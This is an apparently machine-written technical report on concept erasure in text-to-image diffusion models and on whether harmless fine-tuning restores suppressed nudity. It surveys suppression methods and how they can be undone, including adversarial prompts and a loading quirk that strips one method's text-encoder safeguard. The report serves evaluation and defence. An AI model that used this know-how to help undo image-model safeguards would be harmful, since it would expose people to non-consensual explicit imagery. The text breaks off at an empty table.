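# Whether the safety of text-to-image diffusion models survives harmless fine-tuning, and how to test it

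## Background: image generators, suppressed concepts and later fine-tuning

Text-to-image diffusion models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train them on large collections of captioned images from the web. The collection behind Stable Diffusion, the best-known open family, includes pornography and copyrighted work, and a model trained on it can produce both. To prevent this, a developer can alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, until the model no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity or a celebrity's face. Researchers call this procedure concept erasure, unlearning or safety alignment; this report uses "suppression method" for all three. It calls the unwanted concept the suppressed concept, the original model the base model, and the altered model the suppressed model.

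Models are often trained further after a concept has been suppressed. For example, suppose a company offers an image generator as a service and has suppressed nudity in it. A customer, perhaps a games studio, wants pictures in its own cartoon style, so the company trains the suppressed model on a few hundred of the studio's captioned drawings, none of which shows a naked body. The new pictures come out in the right style, and nobody at the studio has a reason to type a prompt about nudity. The company cannot tell from the cartoons whether the suppression has held. To find out, it has to give the retrained model prompts that call for nudity, count how often nudity appears, and compare the count with the one from before the cartoon training.

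In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) describe a provider in this position and warn that the loss is hard to detect because image quality stays high. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this case experimentally, with Pokémon pictures as the cartoons, and found that nude images became more frequent.

### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is trained to estimate the noise in a noisy picture. During training, the program adds a known amount of random noise to a picture from the training set and gives the result to the network along with the picture's caption. The network estimates the noise, and the program adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimate closer to the noise it added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats this a few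 dozen times.

Doing this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper Stable Diffusion is based on, moved the process to a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a separate network turns a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each (16,384), and turns the finished grid back into pixels.

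Write $z_0$ for the latent of a training picture, $\epsilon$ for the random noise, $t$ for the noise level and $c$ for the encoded caption. The noisy latent and the training loss are

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost all noise), and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The loss is the average squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate of it.

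Fine-tuning on cartoons normally uses this same loss, computed on the cartoons instead of the original collection. The loss then measures only errors on cartoons, so it doesn't penalize the model for regaining the ability to depict naked bodies.

The caption reaches the image network through a text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 this is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. The encoder has 123 million weights and the image network has about 860 million, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

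Words steer the picture in the cross-attention layers. Let $F$ be the image features at one layer, one row per position in the grid, and $C$ the encoded prompt, one row per token. The layer computes

$$Q = FW_Q^\top,\quad K = CW_K^\top,\quad V = CW_V^\top,\qquad \text{output} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Each position in the picture supplies a query, and each token supplies a key and a value. Multiplying a query by the keys gives one score per token. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query, keeps them in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. The position then receives an average of the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. With the prompt "a red fox in snow", a position where the fox is taking shape might draw mostly on "red" and "fox", and a position near the edge mostly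 on "snow". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each cross-attention layer has its own $W_K$ and $W_V$, and the prompt enters the image network only through these matrices. They are therefore an obvious place to intervene, and some suppression methods edit them directly.

One more device acts when the program generates a picture. Under classifier-free guidance, the network estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

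$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

When the guidance scale $w$ is 1, this is the ordinary estimate. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5, which multiplies the prompt's contribution by seven and a half. A faint remaining response to the word "nude" may therefore be visible only at a high scale. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires keeping $w$ and the sampler (the rule for removing noise step by step) the same, as Alam and colleagues do throughout their evaluations.

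### The models in use

A handful of open models, the backbones, carry nearly all of this research.

| Backbone | Image network | Text encoders | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | U-Net, about 860 million weights | one | noise |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | U-Net of similar size | one, larger | noise, or a mixture of noise and picture |
| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net, about three times larger | two | noise |
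| Stable Diffusion 3 | diffusion transformer | three | direction from noise to picture |
| FLUX.1 | diffusion transformer | two | direction from noise to picture |

A U-Net processes the latent at several resolutions. Its first half shrinks the grid step by step, its second half enlarges it again, and direct links carry detail from each level of the first half to the matching level of the second. Cross-attention layers sit at several of these levels. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) attribute the XL version's larger size mainly to more attention blocks and to the wider text input that comes with the second encoder.

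A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token, and passes all the tokens through a stack of identical blocks. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, text and image tokens attend to one another in a shared attention operation, so there is no separate cross-attention layer whose $W_K$ and $W_V$ handle only words. A suppression method written for those matrices must be redesigned for the newer models, and a result from Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not carry over to them. Alam and colleagues made their main comparison on 1.5 and repeated parts of it on the other backbones.

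Kim and colleagues point out that the makers of FLUX.1 have not published how much safety work went into it. A tester can measure the model before and after fine-tuning, but has no version from before the safety work to compare it with.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and DreamBooth

Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the image network. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, that network has 860 million weights, so each customer's fine-tuned version is a new file of about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

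Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper and more common route. The trainer freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns an addition to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and the constant $a$ sets the strength of the addition. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a $W_K$ at the highest-resolution level converts 768 text numbers into 320 image features, so it has 320 × 768 = 245,760 weights. At rank 8, $B$ is 320 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 768, so the trainer adjusts 8 × (320 + 768) = 8,704 numbers, about 3.5% of the number in $W_K$. Rank 16 doubles that to 7.1%. The percentage is lower for larger matrices, and for a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix at rank 8 it is 1.25%.

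$B$ usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the suppressed model. After training, the user can keep the LoRA as a small separate file or permanently add $BA$ to $W$. If $BA$ is added to $W$, generation takes no more computation than before.

A LoRA leaves the suppressed weights $W$ frozen, but the model computes with the sum $W'$, so the addition can offset part of what the suppression method did to $W$. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can take, but not its size in any of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether a LoRA trained on cartoons does offset the suppression.

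DreamBooth, which researchers at Google introduced in 2022, personalises a model by teaching it one particular dog, face or object from three to five photographs. The user captions the photographs with a rare token and a class word, such as "a photo of sks dog", and fine-tunes the model until the token produces that dog. Training on so few pictures may make the model give every dog the same features, so DreamBooth adds a second loss term on ordinary dog pictures that the model generated before training. Users often combine DreamBooth, which specifies the data and the loss, with LoRA, which limits which parameters can change. In a safety test, the training data may not be harmless if the class word is "person" and the generated pictures come from the base model instead of the suppressed one, because some of them may contain nudity.

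### Where a safeguard can sit

Changing the weights is one of several ways to keep unwanted pictures from users, and later training affects each of them differently.

The earliest safeguard is training-data filtering, in which the developer removes explicit pictures so that the model has few to learn from. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2. Filters miss some explicit pictures in collections as large as these training sets, and Kim and colleagues give imperfect filtering as one reason suppression methods exist.

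A prompt filter is a separate program that rejects requests based on their wording. An image checker, such as Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker, classifies the finished picture and withholds it if it is explicit. Both sit outside the image network, so the studio's cartoon training doesn't change them, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Suppression in the weights is included in every copy of the model, which appeals to developers who release models openly. However, fine-tuning changes those same weights.

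Companies that sell fine-tuning often also screen the customer's pictures. This screening would correctly pass the cartoon drawings, because they contain nothing harmful.

A provider may run all of these together. To learn whether the suppression itself still works, the tester must switch off the prompt filter and the image checker. Otherwise a low count of nude pictures may only show that the checker works.

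### What counts as harmless fine-tuning

Harmless fine-tuning, which papers call "benign", is further training on data without the suppressed content, by someone who does not want to restore that content. Alam and colleagues call this person an "unintentional attacker" and set three conditions: the training data contain no harmful content, they consist of ordinary or specialised harmless samples, and the training follows a standard objective. The person also does not know which concepts the developer suppressed.

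They measure the damage as drift, which is the harmful-output rate $h$ after fine-tuning minus $h$ before it. The rate $h$ is the share of images from a fixed set of test prompts that a detector (an automatic classifier) marks as containing the suppressed content. If the detector marks 2% of the images before the cartoon training and 9% after it, the drift is 7 percentage points.

Deliberately removing a model's suppression is a different problem from losing it through harmless fine-tuning. Someone who wants nudity back can train the model on nude pictures. A subtler attacker who knows what the developer suppressed can pick innocent-looking pictures from a related subject. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examines the deepfake generators that people with such aims share on the model-hosting sites Civitai and Hugging Face. Surviving harmless fine-tuning is a lower standard, and a suppression method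 that meets it may still fail against an attacker. If a method doesn't meet it, customers who mean no harm can undo the suppression.

The line between the two is less clear than the definition suggests. Alam and colleagues require data unrelated to the suppressed concept, yet their everyday examples for a model with nudity suppressed are beach photography and classical sculpture, and many classical statues are nude. Whether sculpture photographs count as harmless therefore depends on how the tester defines "nudity". The choice matters because Kim and colleagues report a stronger effect when the training pictures are closer to the suppressed concept. The cartoon case avoids this problem, which is a good reason to begin with it.

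### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Image tools with few safeguards are easy to find. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a July report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined Spaces, the browser demos that Hugging Face hosts. Seven of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces undressed the person in an AI-generated test picture after one plain request. A language model reviewed the code of popular Spaces and found output checks in 3% of them and input checks in none.

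Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). For providers, the ban covers systems built to produce such material. It also covers systems without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation's article on the ban does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a customer's LoRA would count as a significant modification.

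Neither the report nor the ban is evidence about harmless fine-tuning. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested models as they found them and did not compare any model before and after further training. The regulation imposes a duty but provides no measurements.

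## How suppression methods change a model

Testing whether fine-tuning on cartoons undoes the suppression of nudity requires a suppressed model, and researchers have published more than a dozen ways to make one. The most important facts about a method for this test are which weights it changes and how it finds their new values.

Which weights a suppression method changes determines whether later training can overwrite those changes directly. A customer's LoRA usually attaches to the attention layers of the image network and leaves the text encoder alone, so it can directly overwrite suppression in those layers but affects suppression in the text encoder only indirectly.

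Some methods compute the new weights by gradient training, which makes many small corrections to lower a loss. Others solve an equation for the weights directly, which papers call a closed-form edit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, and *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) adds a hybrid class for a method that does both. A closed-form edit gives the same weights every time it is run on the same inputs, but gradient training samples random noise, so each run gives a different model. A tester may therefore need models from several training runs to separate the method's effect from random variation.

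Most of the methods below date from 2023 and 2024. They introduced the main ideas and are still common baselines, but newer designs now exist.

### ESD and SDD: training on the model's own predictions

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of the unwanted concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, use the base model itself as the source of training examples. Given a noisy latent, the base model makes one noise estimate for the prompt "nudity" and another for the empty prompt. The difference between them is what the word contributes. ESD trains a copy of the model to go the opposite way when the prompt is "nudity":

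$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen weights of the base model, $\theta$ for the weights being trained, $c$ for the encoded word "nudity", and $\eta$ for the strength of the push. The loss is the squared distance between the two sides. The right side is the classifier-free guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $w$.

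Suppose the base model estimates one number in the latent as 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "nudity", so the word adds 0.3. The target is then 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 with $\eta=1$, and 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7 with $\eta=3$.

The formula follows from a statement about probabilities. The aim is a model in which a picture $x$ becomes less likely the more confidently the base model would attach the concept $c$ to it:

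$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and Bayes' rule expresses $P(c\mid x)$ in terms of the probabilities of the picture with and without the prompt. A diffusion model's noise estimate is, up to a scaling factor, the gradient of the log of one of these probabilities, so taking gradients and substituting the noise estimates for them gives the training target.

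In each training step, the model being trained partly denoises a latent for the prompt "nudity". The frozen model then estimates the noise in that latent twice. Training combines the two estimates into a target and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the trained model's own estimate closer to it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran 1,000 steps, each with one latent.

A stronger push (a larger $\eta$) removes more nudity but does more damage to other pictures. In one test of ESD, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of nudity cases and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. The figures were 88% and 14% with $\eta=3$, and 92% and 34% with $\eta=10$. An ESD result reported without $\eta$ therefore omits a setting that affects both safety and utility.

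ESD also comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the image network, and ESD-u trains the rest of that network. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues recommend ESD-x for an artist's style, which a user normally requests by name, and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They tested ESD-u on I2P, a public collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to make Stable Diffusion produce inappropriate images. The base model, version 1.4, produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts, and ESD-u produced 134.

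Safe self-distillation, or SDD, replaces the push with a simpler target. In Kim, Jung and colleagues' *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), the estimate for "nudity" should equal the estimate for no prompt at all:

$$L_{\text{SDD}}=\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\operatorname{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, marks the empty-prompt estimate as a fixed target, so training moves the "nudity" estimate towards it. In the one-number example, the target is 0.2.

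SDD trains only the cross-attention layers. It also keeps a running average of the model's weights during training. The averaged weights change more slowly, so they lose less of the model's other knowledge. The model with these weights generates the latents for training and is the final suppressed model. To suppress several concepts, SDD picks one at random to generate each latent but puts all their names into the prompt $c$.

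The two targets behave differently under guidance. Suppose each method reaches its target exactly and leaves the empty-prompt estimate unchanged. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the base model's guided estimate in the example is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. ESD with $\eta=1$ gives 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, a large shift in the opposite direction. SDD gives 0.2 at every scale because its prompted and empty-prompt estimates are equal. Changing the guidance scale between two measurements can therefore alter an ESD model's score without any change in its weights.

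Kim, Jung and colleagues also disagree with the advice to use ESD-u for nudity. They generated 5,000 images from prompts consisting of a country's name and the word "body". A detector marked as nude 74.2% of the images from the base model, 43.3% from ESD-u, 14.3% from ESD-x (both at $\eta=3$) and 1.7% from SDD. The prompts probably explain much of the conflict. Each contained a word closely tied to nudity, which suits a method that changes how the model responds to words, whereas many I2P prompts contain no reference to the body. Changing the test prompts can therefore reverse the ranking of two suppression methods, even before any fine-tuning.

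### UCE: solving for the new weights

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, edits a model's weights without training (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*). It changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the cross-attention matrices that turn each encoded word into a key and a value. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, these matrices hold about 19 million weights across 16 layers, or 2.2% of the image network.

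The user draws up two lists. List $E$ contains the concepts to redirect, each with a destination: an artist's name might go to "art", and "nudity" to the empty prompt. List $P$ contains concepts to preserve. For each matrix, UCE looks for new weights $W$ that treat every concept $c_i$ in $E$ as the old weights treated its destination $c_i^*$, and every concept $c_j$ in $P$ as before:

$$\min_W\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2 .$$

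This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points. Setting its derivative to zero leaves a linear equation with the solution

$$W=W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{E}c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

A small case shows what the formula does. Let each encoded word have two numbers instead of 768, and let $W^{\text{old}}$ be the identity matrix, so that every word's output equals its input. Take "nude" as (1, 1), its destination "person" as (1, 0.5), and "tree", which is to be preserved, as (1, 0). The two brackets are

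$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

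The edit halves the second number in every word's output. "Nude" now produces (1, 0.5), the old output of "person", and "tree" still produces (1, 0). But "person" was not listed as a concept to preserve, and its output has changed from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.25). The edit also changes the outputs of other words that share a direction with the suppressed concept, unless the user lists them as concepts to preserve.

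With real encodings, the inverse exists only if the listed concepts span all 768 dimensions, which a short list cannot do. UCE therefore adds a preservation term along each of the 768 axes. These terms make the equation solvable, but the solution meets the user's requests only approximately. In the small example, adding them with a weight of 0.1 maps "nude" to (1, 0.54) instead of (1, 0.5) and "tree" to (1, −0.04) instead of (1, 0).

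Even with a preservation list, removing many artists can damage a model. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues removed growing numbers of artists from Stable Diffusion while preserving the rest of a set of 1,000. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was 31.3 for the base model and 30.1 after 100 removals, but fell to 21.1 after 500. The model with 500 artists removed would be a poor subject for a fine-tuning test because it no longer follows ordinary prompts well.

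In the UCE paper's tests on the I2P prompts, UCE removed 49% of the nude images and ESD-u removed 64%. The original ESD paper reported 83% for ESD-u, even though it used the same prompts and a version of the same detector, and the two papers share three authors. Scores from different papers are therefore an unreliable basis for comparing methods. One passage in the UCE paper also describes ESD-u as training only the cross-attention layers, which is what ESD-x does, so anyone reproducing the comparison could train the wrong variant.

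*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that the equation applies to any network with linear cross-attention projections. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 have no separate cross-attention layers, so testers need to adapt the equation for these models and should report what they changed.

### RECE and MACE: two extensions of the equation

UCE redirects the word "nudity", but another encoding may still produce the old result. In the small case, an input of (1, 2) leaves the edited matrix as (1, 1), exactly what "nude" used to produce. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, look for such inputs and suppress them as well. Their method, RECE, starts from a UCE edit and solves for the encoding $c'$ that best restores the suppressed concept across all the edited matrices:

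$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2 .$$

This problem also has an exact solution. RECE adds $c'$ to the concepts to redirect, solves the UCE equation again, and repeats the cycle, three times for nudity. The last term keeps $c'$ small, because redirecting a large $c'$ degraded images of unrelated things. The whole procedure takes about three seconds and changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$.

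On the I2P prompts, a detector found 646 nude body parts in the base model's images, 186 in UCE's and 66 in RECE's. In the small case, redirecting (1, 2) to the original output of "person" makes the edited matrix keep a quarter of the second number instead of half, so the input that restores "nude" moves from (1, 2) to (1, 4). Each round of RECE's search makes the restoring input larger and perhaps harder to reach with ordinary words, but does not eliminate it.

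MACE, short for mass concept erasure, deals with information about a concept that spreads to other words in the prompt. Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds information from earlier words to the encoding of each word, so in "an airplane over a field" the encoding of "field" also contains information about "airplane". In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the encoding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy using only the information that had spread to the rest of the prompt.

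MACE therefore begins with an equation like UCE's but applies it to the surrounding words. The new matrices map "field" in the airplane prompt to the output the old ones gave for "field" when the prompt had "sky" instead of "airplane". This step leaves the unwanted word itself unchanged.

Next, MACE trains a separate LoRA for each concept. It generates eight pictures of the concept and uses a segmentation program to mark where in each picture the concept appears. The LoRA learns to reduce the attention that those places pay to the unwanted words:

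$$\min\;\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{l}\lVert A^{\,i}_{t,l}\odot M\rVert^2 .$$

$A^{\,i}_{t,l}$ is the attention to word $i$ at layer $l$ and noise level $t$, $S$ is the set of unwanted words, and the mask $M$ keeps only the marked places. Training concentrates on low noise levels, where a face becomes recognizable as a particular person. At high noise levels the picture is still a vague outline that could fit many people, so suppressing Bill Clinton there could also damage images of everyone else named Bill.

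Finally, a second least-squares equation merges all the LoRAs into one pair of matrices per layer. Lu and colleagues suppressed 100 concepts at once in this way. The finished model has no separate LoRA files, and its changes are all in $W_K$ and $W_V$, as with UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe MACE's LoRA as changing the rest of the model, but the MACE paper contradicts this.

### SalUn, ScissorHands and EraseDiff: choosing weights by influence

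ESD, UCE and their relatives pick a part of the network in advance. SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, lets the data decide. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, run pictures of the unwanted concept through the model and compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how strongly each weight affects the model's error on those pictures. A mask $m$ then selects the weights whose gradient exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

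$$m=\mathbb{1}\big(|\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f(\theta_o)|\ge\gamma\big),\qquad \theta_u=\theta_o+m\odot\Delta\theta .$$

The original weights are $\theta_o$, the learned change is $\Delta\theta$, and $\ell_f$ is the loss on the unwanted pictures. Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ at the median gradient, so half of the weights can change and the other half stay frozen. Training then makes the estimate for the unwanted concept $c$ match the estimate for a different concept $c'$, while the ordinary diffusion loss on other pictures, $L_r$, preserves quality:

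$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_u}(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta_u}(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2+\beta L_r .$$

The mask is needed in image generators. When Fan and colleagues instead chose the same share of weights at random, the model sometimes produced noise for the suppressed class and worse pictures of other classes.

Wu and Harandi (2024) object in *Scissorhands* that training on mismatched labels may leave information about the unwanted pictures in the model. Their method scores each weight by multiplying its gradient on the unwanted pictures by its current value, then resets the highest-scoring weights to random numbers. This also worsens ordinary pictures, so a second stage trains the whole model to lower its error on pictures to keep and raise it on unwanted ones.

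Repair could bring the concept back if the two kinds of picture resemble each other. ScissorHands guards against this by adjusting each step. Let $g_o$ be the gradient of the repair objective and $g_f$ the gradient of the loss on unwanted pictures. If following $g_o$ would also make the model better at the unwanted pictures, which happens when $g_o\cdot g_f>0$, the program removes the shared part:

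$$g=g_o-\frac{g_o\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f .$$

The repaired model therefore relearns its other abilities but, to a first approximation, gets no better at generating nudity. A customer who fine-tunes the model on cartoons makes no such correction, because they have neither the unwanted pictures nor any reason to compute $g_f$.

EraseDiff belongs with these methods because it also balances removing unwanted pictures against preserving others. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe it as a bi-level optimisation, in which one training problem is nested inside another. The inner problem is to make the model worse at the unwanted concept, and the outer one is to find weights that solve the inner problem while keeping the other pictures good.

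Some suppression methods also train the model on pictures of the kind it should still be able to generate, to preserve quality. If the harmless fine-tuning set resembles those pictures, fine-tuning partly repeats that training, and the test result may not carry over to an unfamiliar style. A careful tester records which pictures the suppression method used and fine-tunes on others.

### SPM, Forget-Me-Not, AdvUnlearn and STEREO

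SPM freezes the original weights and trains one-dimensional adapters beside them. Each adapter works like a rank-1 LoRA, so it needs only 1,088 numbers for a 320 by 768 weight matrix in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The suppression is stored in a small separate file, which is convenient but easy to lose. A tester must load this file both before and after fine-tuning, and record whether the adapter was loaded during fine-tuning.

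Forget-Me-Not uses a loss that pushes the attention scores for the unwanted word towards zero, according to *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of suppression methods. If the scores for "cat" are zero in every part of the picture, the word can't shape the image. MACE's LoRA stage uses a similar loss but applies it only where the object appears.

AdvUnlearn and STEREO train against adversarial prompts, which are inputs that an optimiser has tuned to bring the suppressed concept back. They repeatedly search for such an input and train the model to resist it. RECE follows the same cycle but solves for the input directly instead of searching for it. STEREO works in two stages. It first collects a varied set of strong adversarial prompts, then returns to the base model and changes its image network to suppress the concept against the whole set at once.

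In its standard form, AdvUnlearn instead trains the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged. The network can still generate nudity, but the encoder no longer passes on instructions to do so. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) criticises AdvUnlearn for relying on text alone to represent a concept.

The meaning of the fine-tuning test therefore depends on which parts of the model the studio trains. If it trains only the image network, as most LoRA recipes do, the training can't alter the suppressed encoder, though it can change how the network responds to the encodings. A high score after fine-tuning then shows that the encoder still blocks the concept in this arrangement, not that anything in the image network withstood training on the cartoons. If the studio also trains the text encoder, the fine-tuning tests the suppression method much more directly.

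Many programs load the text encoder from the standard Stable Diffusion files and only the image network from the customer's folder. AdvUnlearn's suppression is in the text encoder, so loading the model this way removes it completely, and the tester would wrongly attribute the loss to fine-tuning on cartoons. A tester can reliably find which files the suppression changed by subtracting the base model's weights from the suppressed model's, file by file. This takes minutes and also exposes mislabelled versions of ESD.

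### What each method changes

| Method | Weights changed | Type of update |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers | Gradient training |
| ESD-u | Image network except cross-attention | Gradient training |
| SDD | Cross-attention layers | Gradient training, averaged over steps |
| UCE | $W_K$ and $W_V$ in cross-attention | Solved equation |
| RECE | $W_K$ and $W_V$ in cross-attention | Solved equation, repeated |
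| MACE | $W_K$ and $W_V$ in cross-attention | Solved equations, with LoRA training between them |
| SalUn | The half with the largest gradients | Gradient training |
| ScissorHands | Whole model | Reset of influential weights, then gradient training |
| EraseDiff | Image network | Gradient training, two nested problems |
| SPM | Added adapters; original weights frozen | Gradient training |
| Forget-Me-Not | Image network, through its attention scores | Gradient training |
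| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder in the standard form | Gradient training against adversarial prompts |
| STEREO | Image network | Gradient training against adversarial prompts, two stages |

Alam and colleagues group the methods differently in *SPQR*, by the point in the model's computation where each is meant to act. They class RECE, MACE and SPM as edits to the encoded prompt, ESD, EraseDiff, SalUn and ScissorHands as edits to attention, and UCE, Forget-Me-Not, AdvUnlearn and STEREO as lasting changes to parameters. These groups don't reliably show which weights each method changes. RECE and UCE change the same matrices with the same equation but are in different groups, while UCE is grouped with AdvUnlearn, which normally changes a different network. Sorting results by the weights in the table is therefore a better way to look for a link between the location of an edit and the return of a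 concept.

Even a correct list of the changed weights doesn't show what happened to the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes avoidance, where the model can still draw the concept but is steered away from it, from removal, where the model can no longer draw it. The small UCE example looks like avoidance because "nude" no longer produces the old output, but (1, 2) does.

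### Newer designs

Designs from 2025 and 2026 move away from retraining large parts of the network. *Empty SPACE* (2026) applies a UCE-style equation repeatedly until the edited cross-attention matrices are sparse (mostly zeros). Nothing in ordinary full training keeps those entries at zero, and adding a LoRA normally makes them nonzero, so a test should check whether the suppression depends on their staying at zero.

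Other designs use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a combination of a few features from a long list. Switching off the features for nudity during image generation suppresses nudity in the picture. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) takes this approach, as does SAeuron, an earlier method cited in *Mosaic* (2026). Cartoon training doesn't change the autoencoder, but it can shift the signals the autoencoder receives, so the old features may fit them less well.

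CURE, also cited in *Mosaic*, finds the subspace that carries a concept and edits the model's representations at right angles to it. CPE adds a small trained gate to each cross-attention layer so that the unwanted words produce nearly the same keys and values as a harmless substitute. *TILDE* (2026) treats suppression as tilting the whole distribution of pictures, which means multiplying each picture's probability by a factor and rescaling, much as ESD's derivation divides by $P(c\mid x)^\eta$.

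None of these mechanisms guarantees that the suppression will survive harmless fine-tuning. A tester should treat SPACE, the autoencoder methods, CURE, CPE and TILDE as unproven on this point until someone has measured the suppression in the same model before and after training on harmless pictures.

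## What happened when suppressed models were fine-tuned on harmless images

Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures made two suppressed versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce more nudity. The share of nude images rose from 11.5% to 17.8% in one and from 3.7% to 21.3% in the other. Other groups have seen suppressed celebrities, cars, guns and Van Gogh's style return in the same way. Depending on the suppression method, fine-tuning undid anywhere from almost none to almost all of the suppression. Several of the largest losses followed training on pictures fairly close to the suppressed concept.

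### Nudity after training on drawings

Kim and colleagues suppressed nudity with ESD and with SDD, then trained each model for 5,000 steps on one of three sets of captioned drawings. The Pokémon set has 848 images and no people. The Naruto set shows characters from a Japanese comic, many of them human. The last set has 1,000 pictures from Danbooru, a website for Japanese-style illustrations. None contain nudity, but some are sexually suggestive, which let Kim and colleagues test data on the border between safe and unsafe.

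They then used four sets of prompts, two that ask for nudity outright and two that only hint at it, and counted the images in which the detector NudeNet found exposed body parts. The table gives the percentage of such images, averaged over the four sets.

| Suppression and fine-tuning | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
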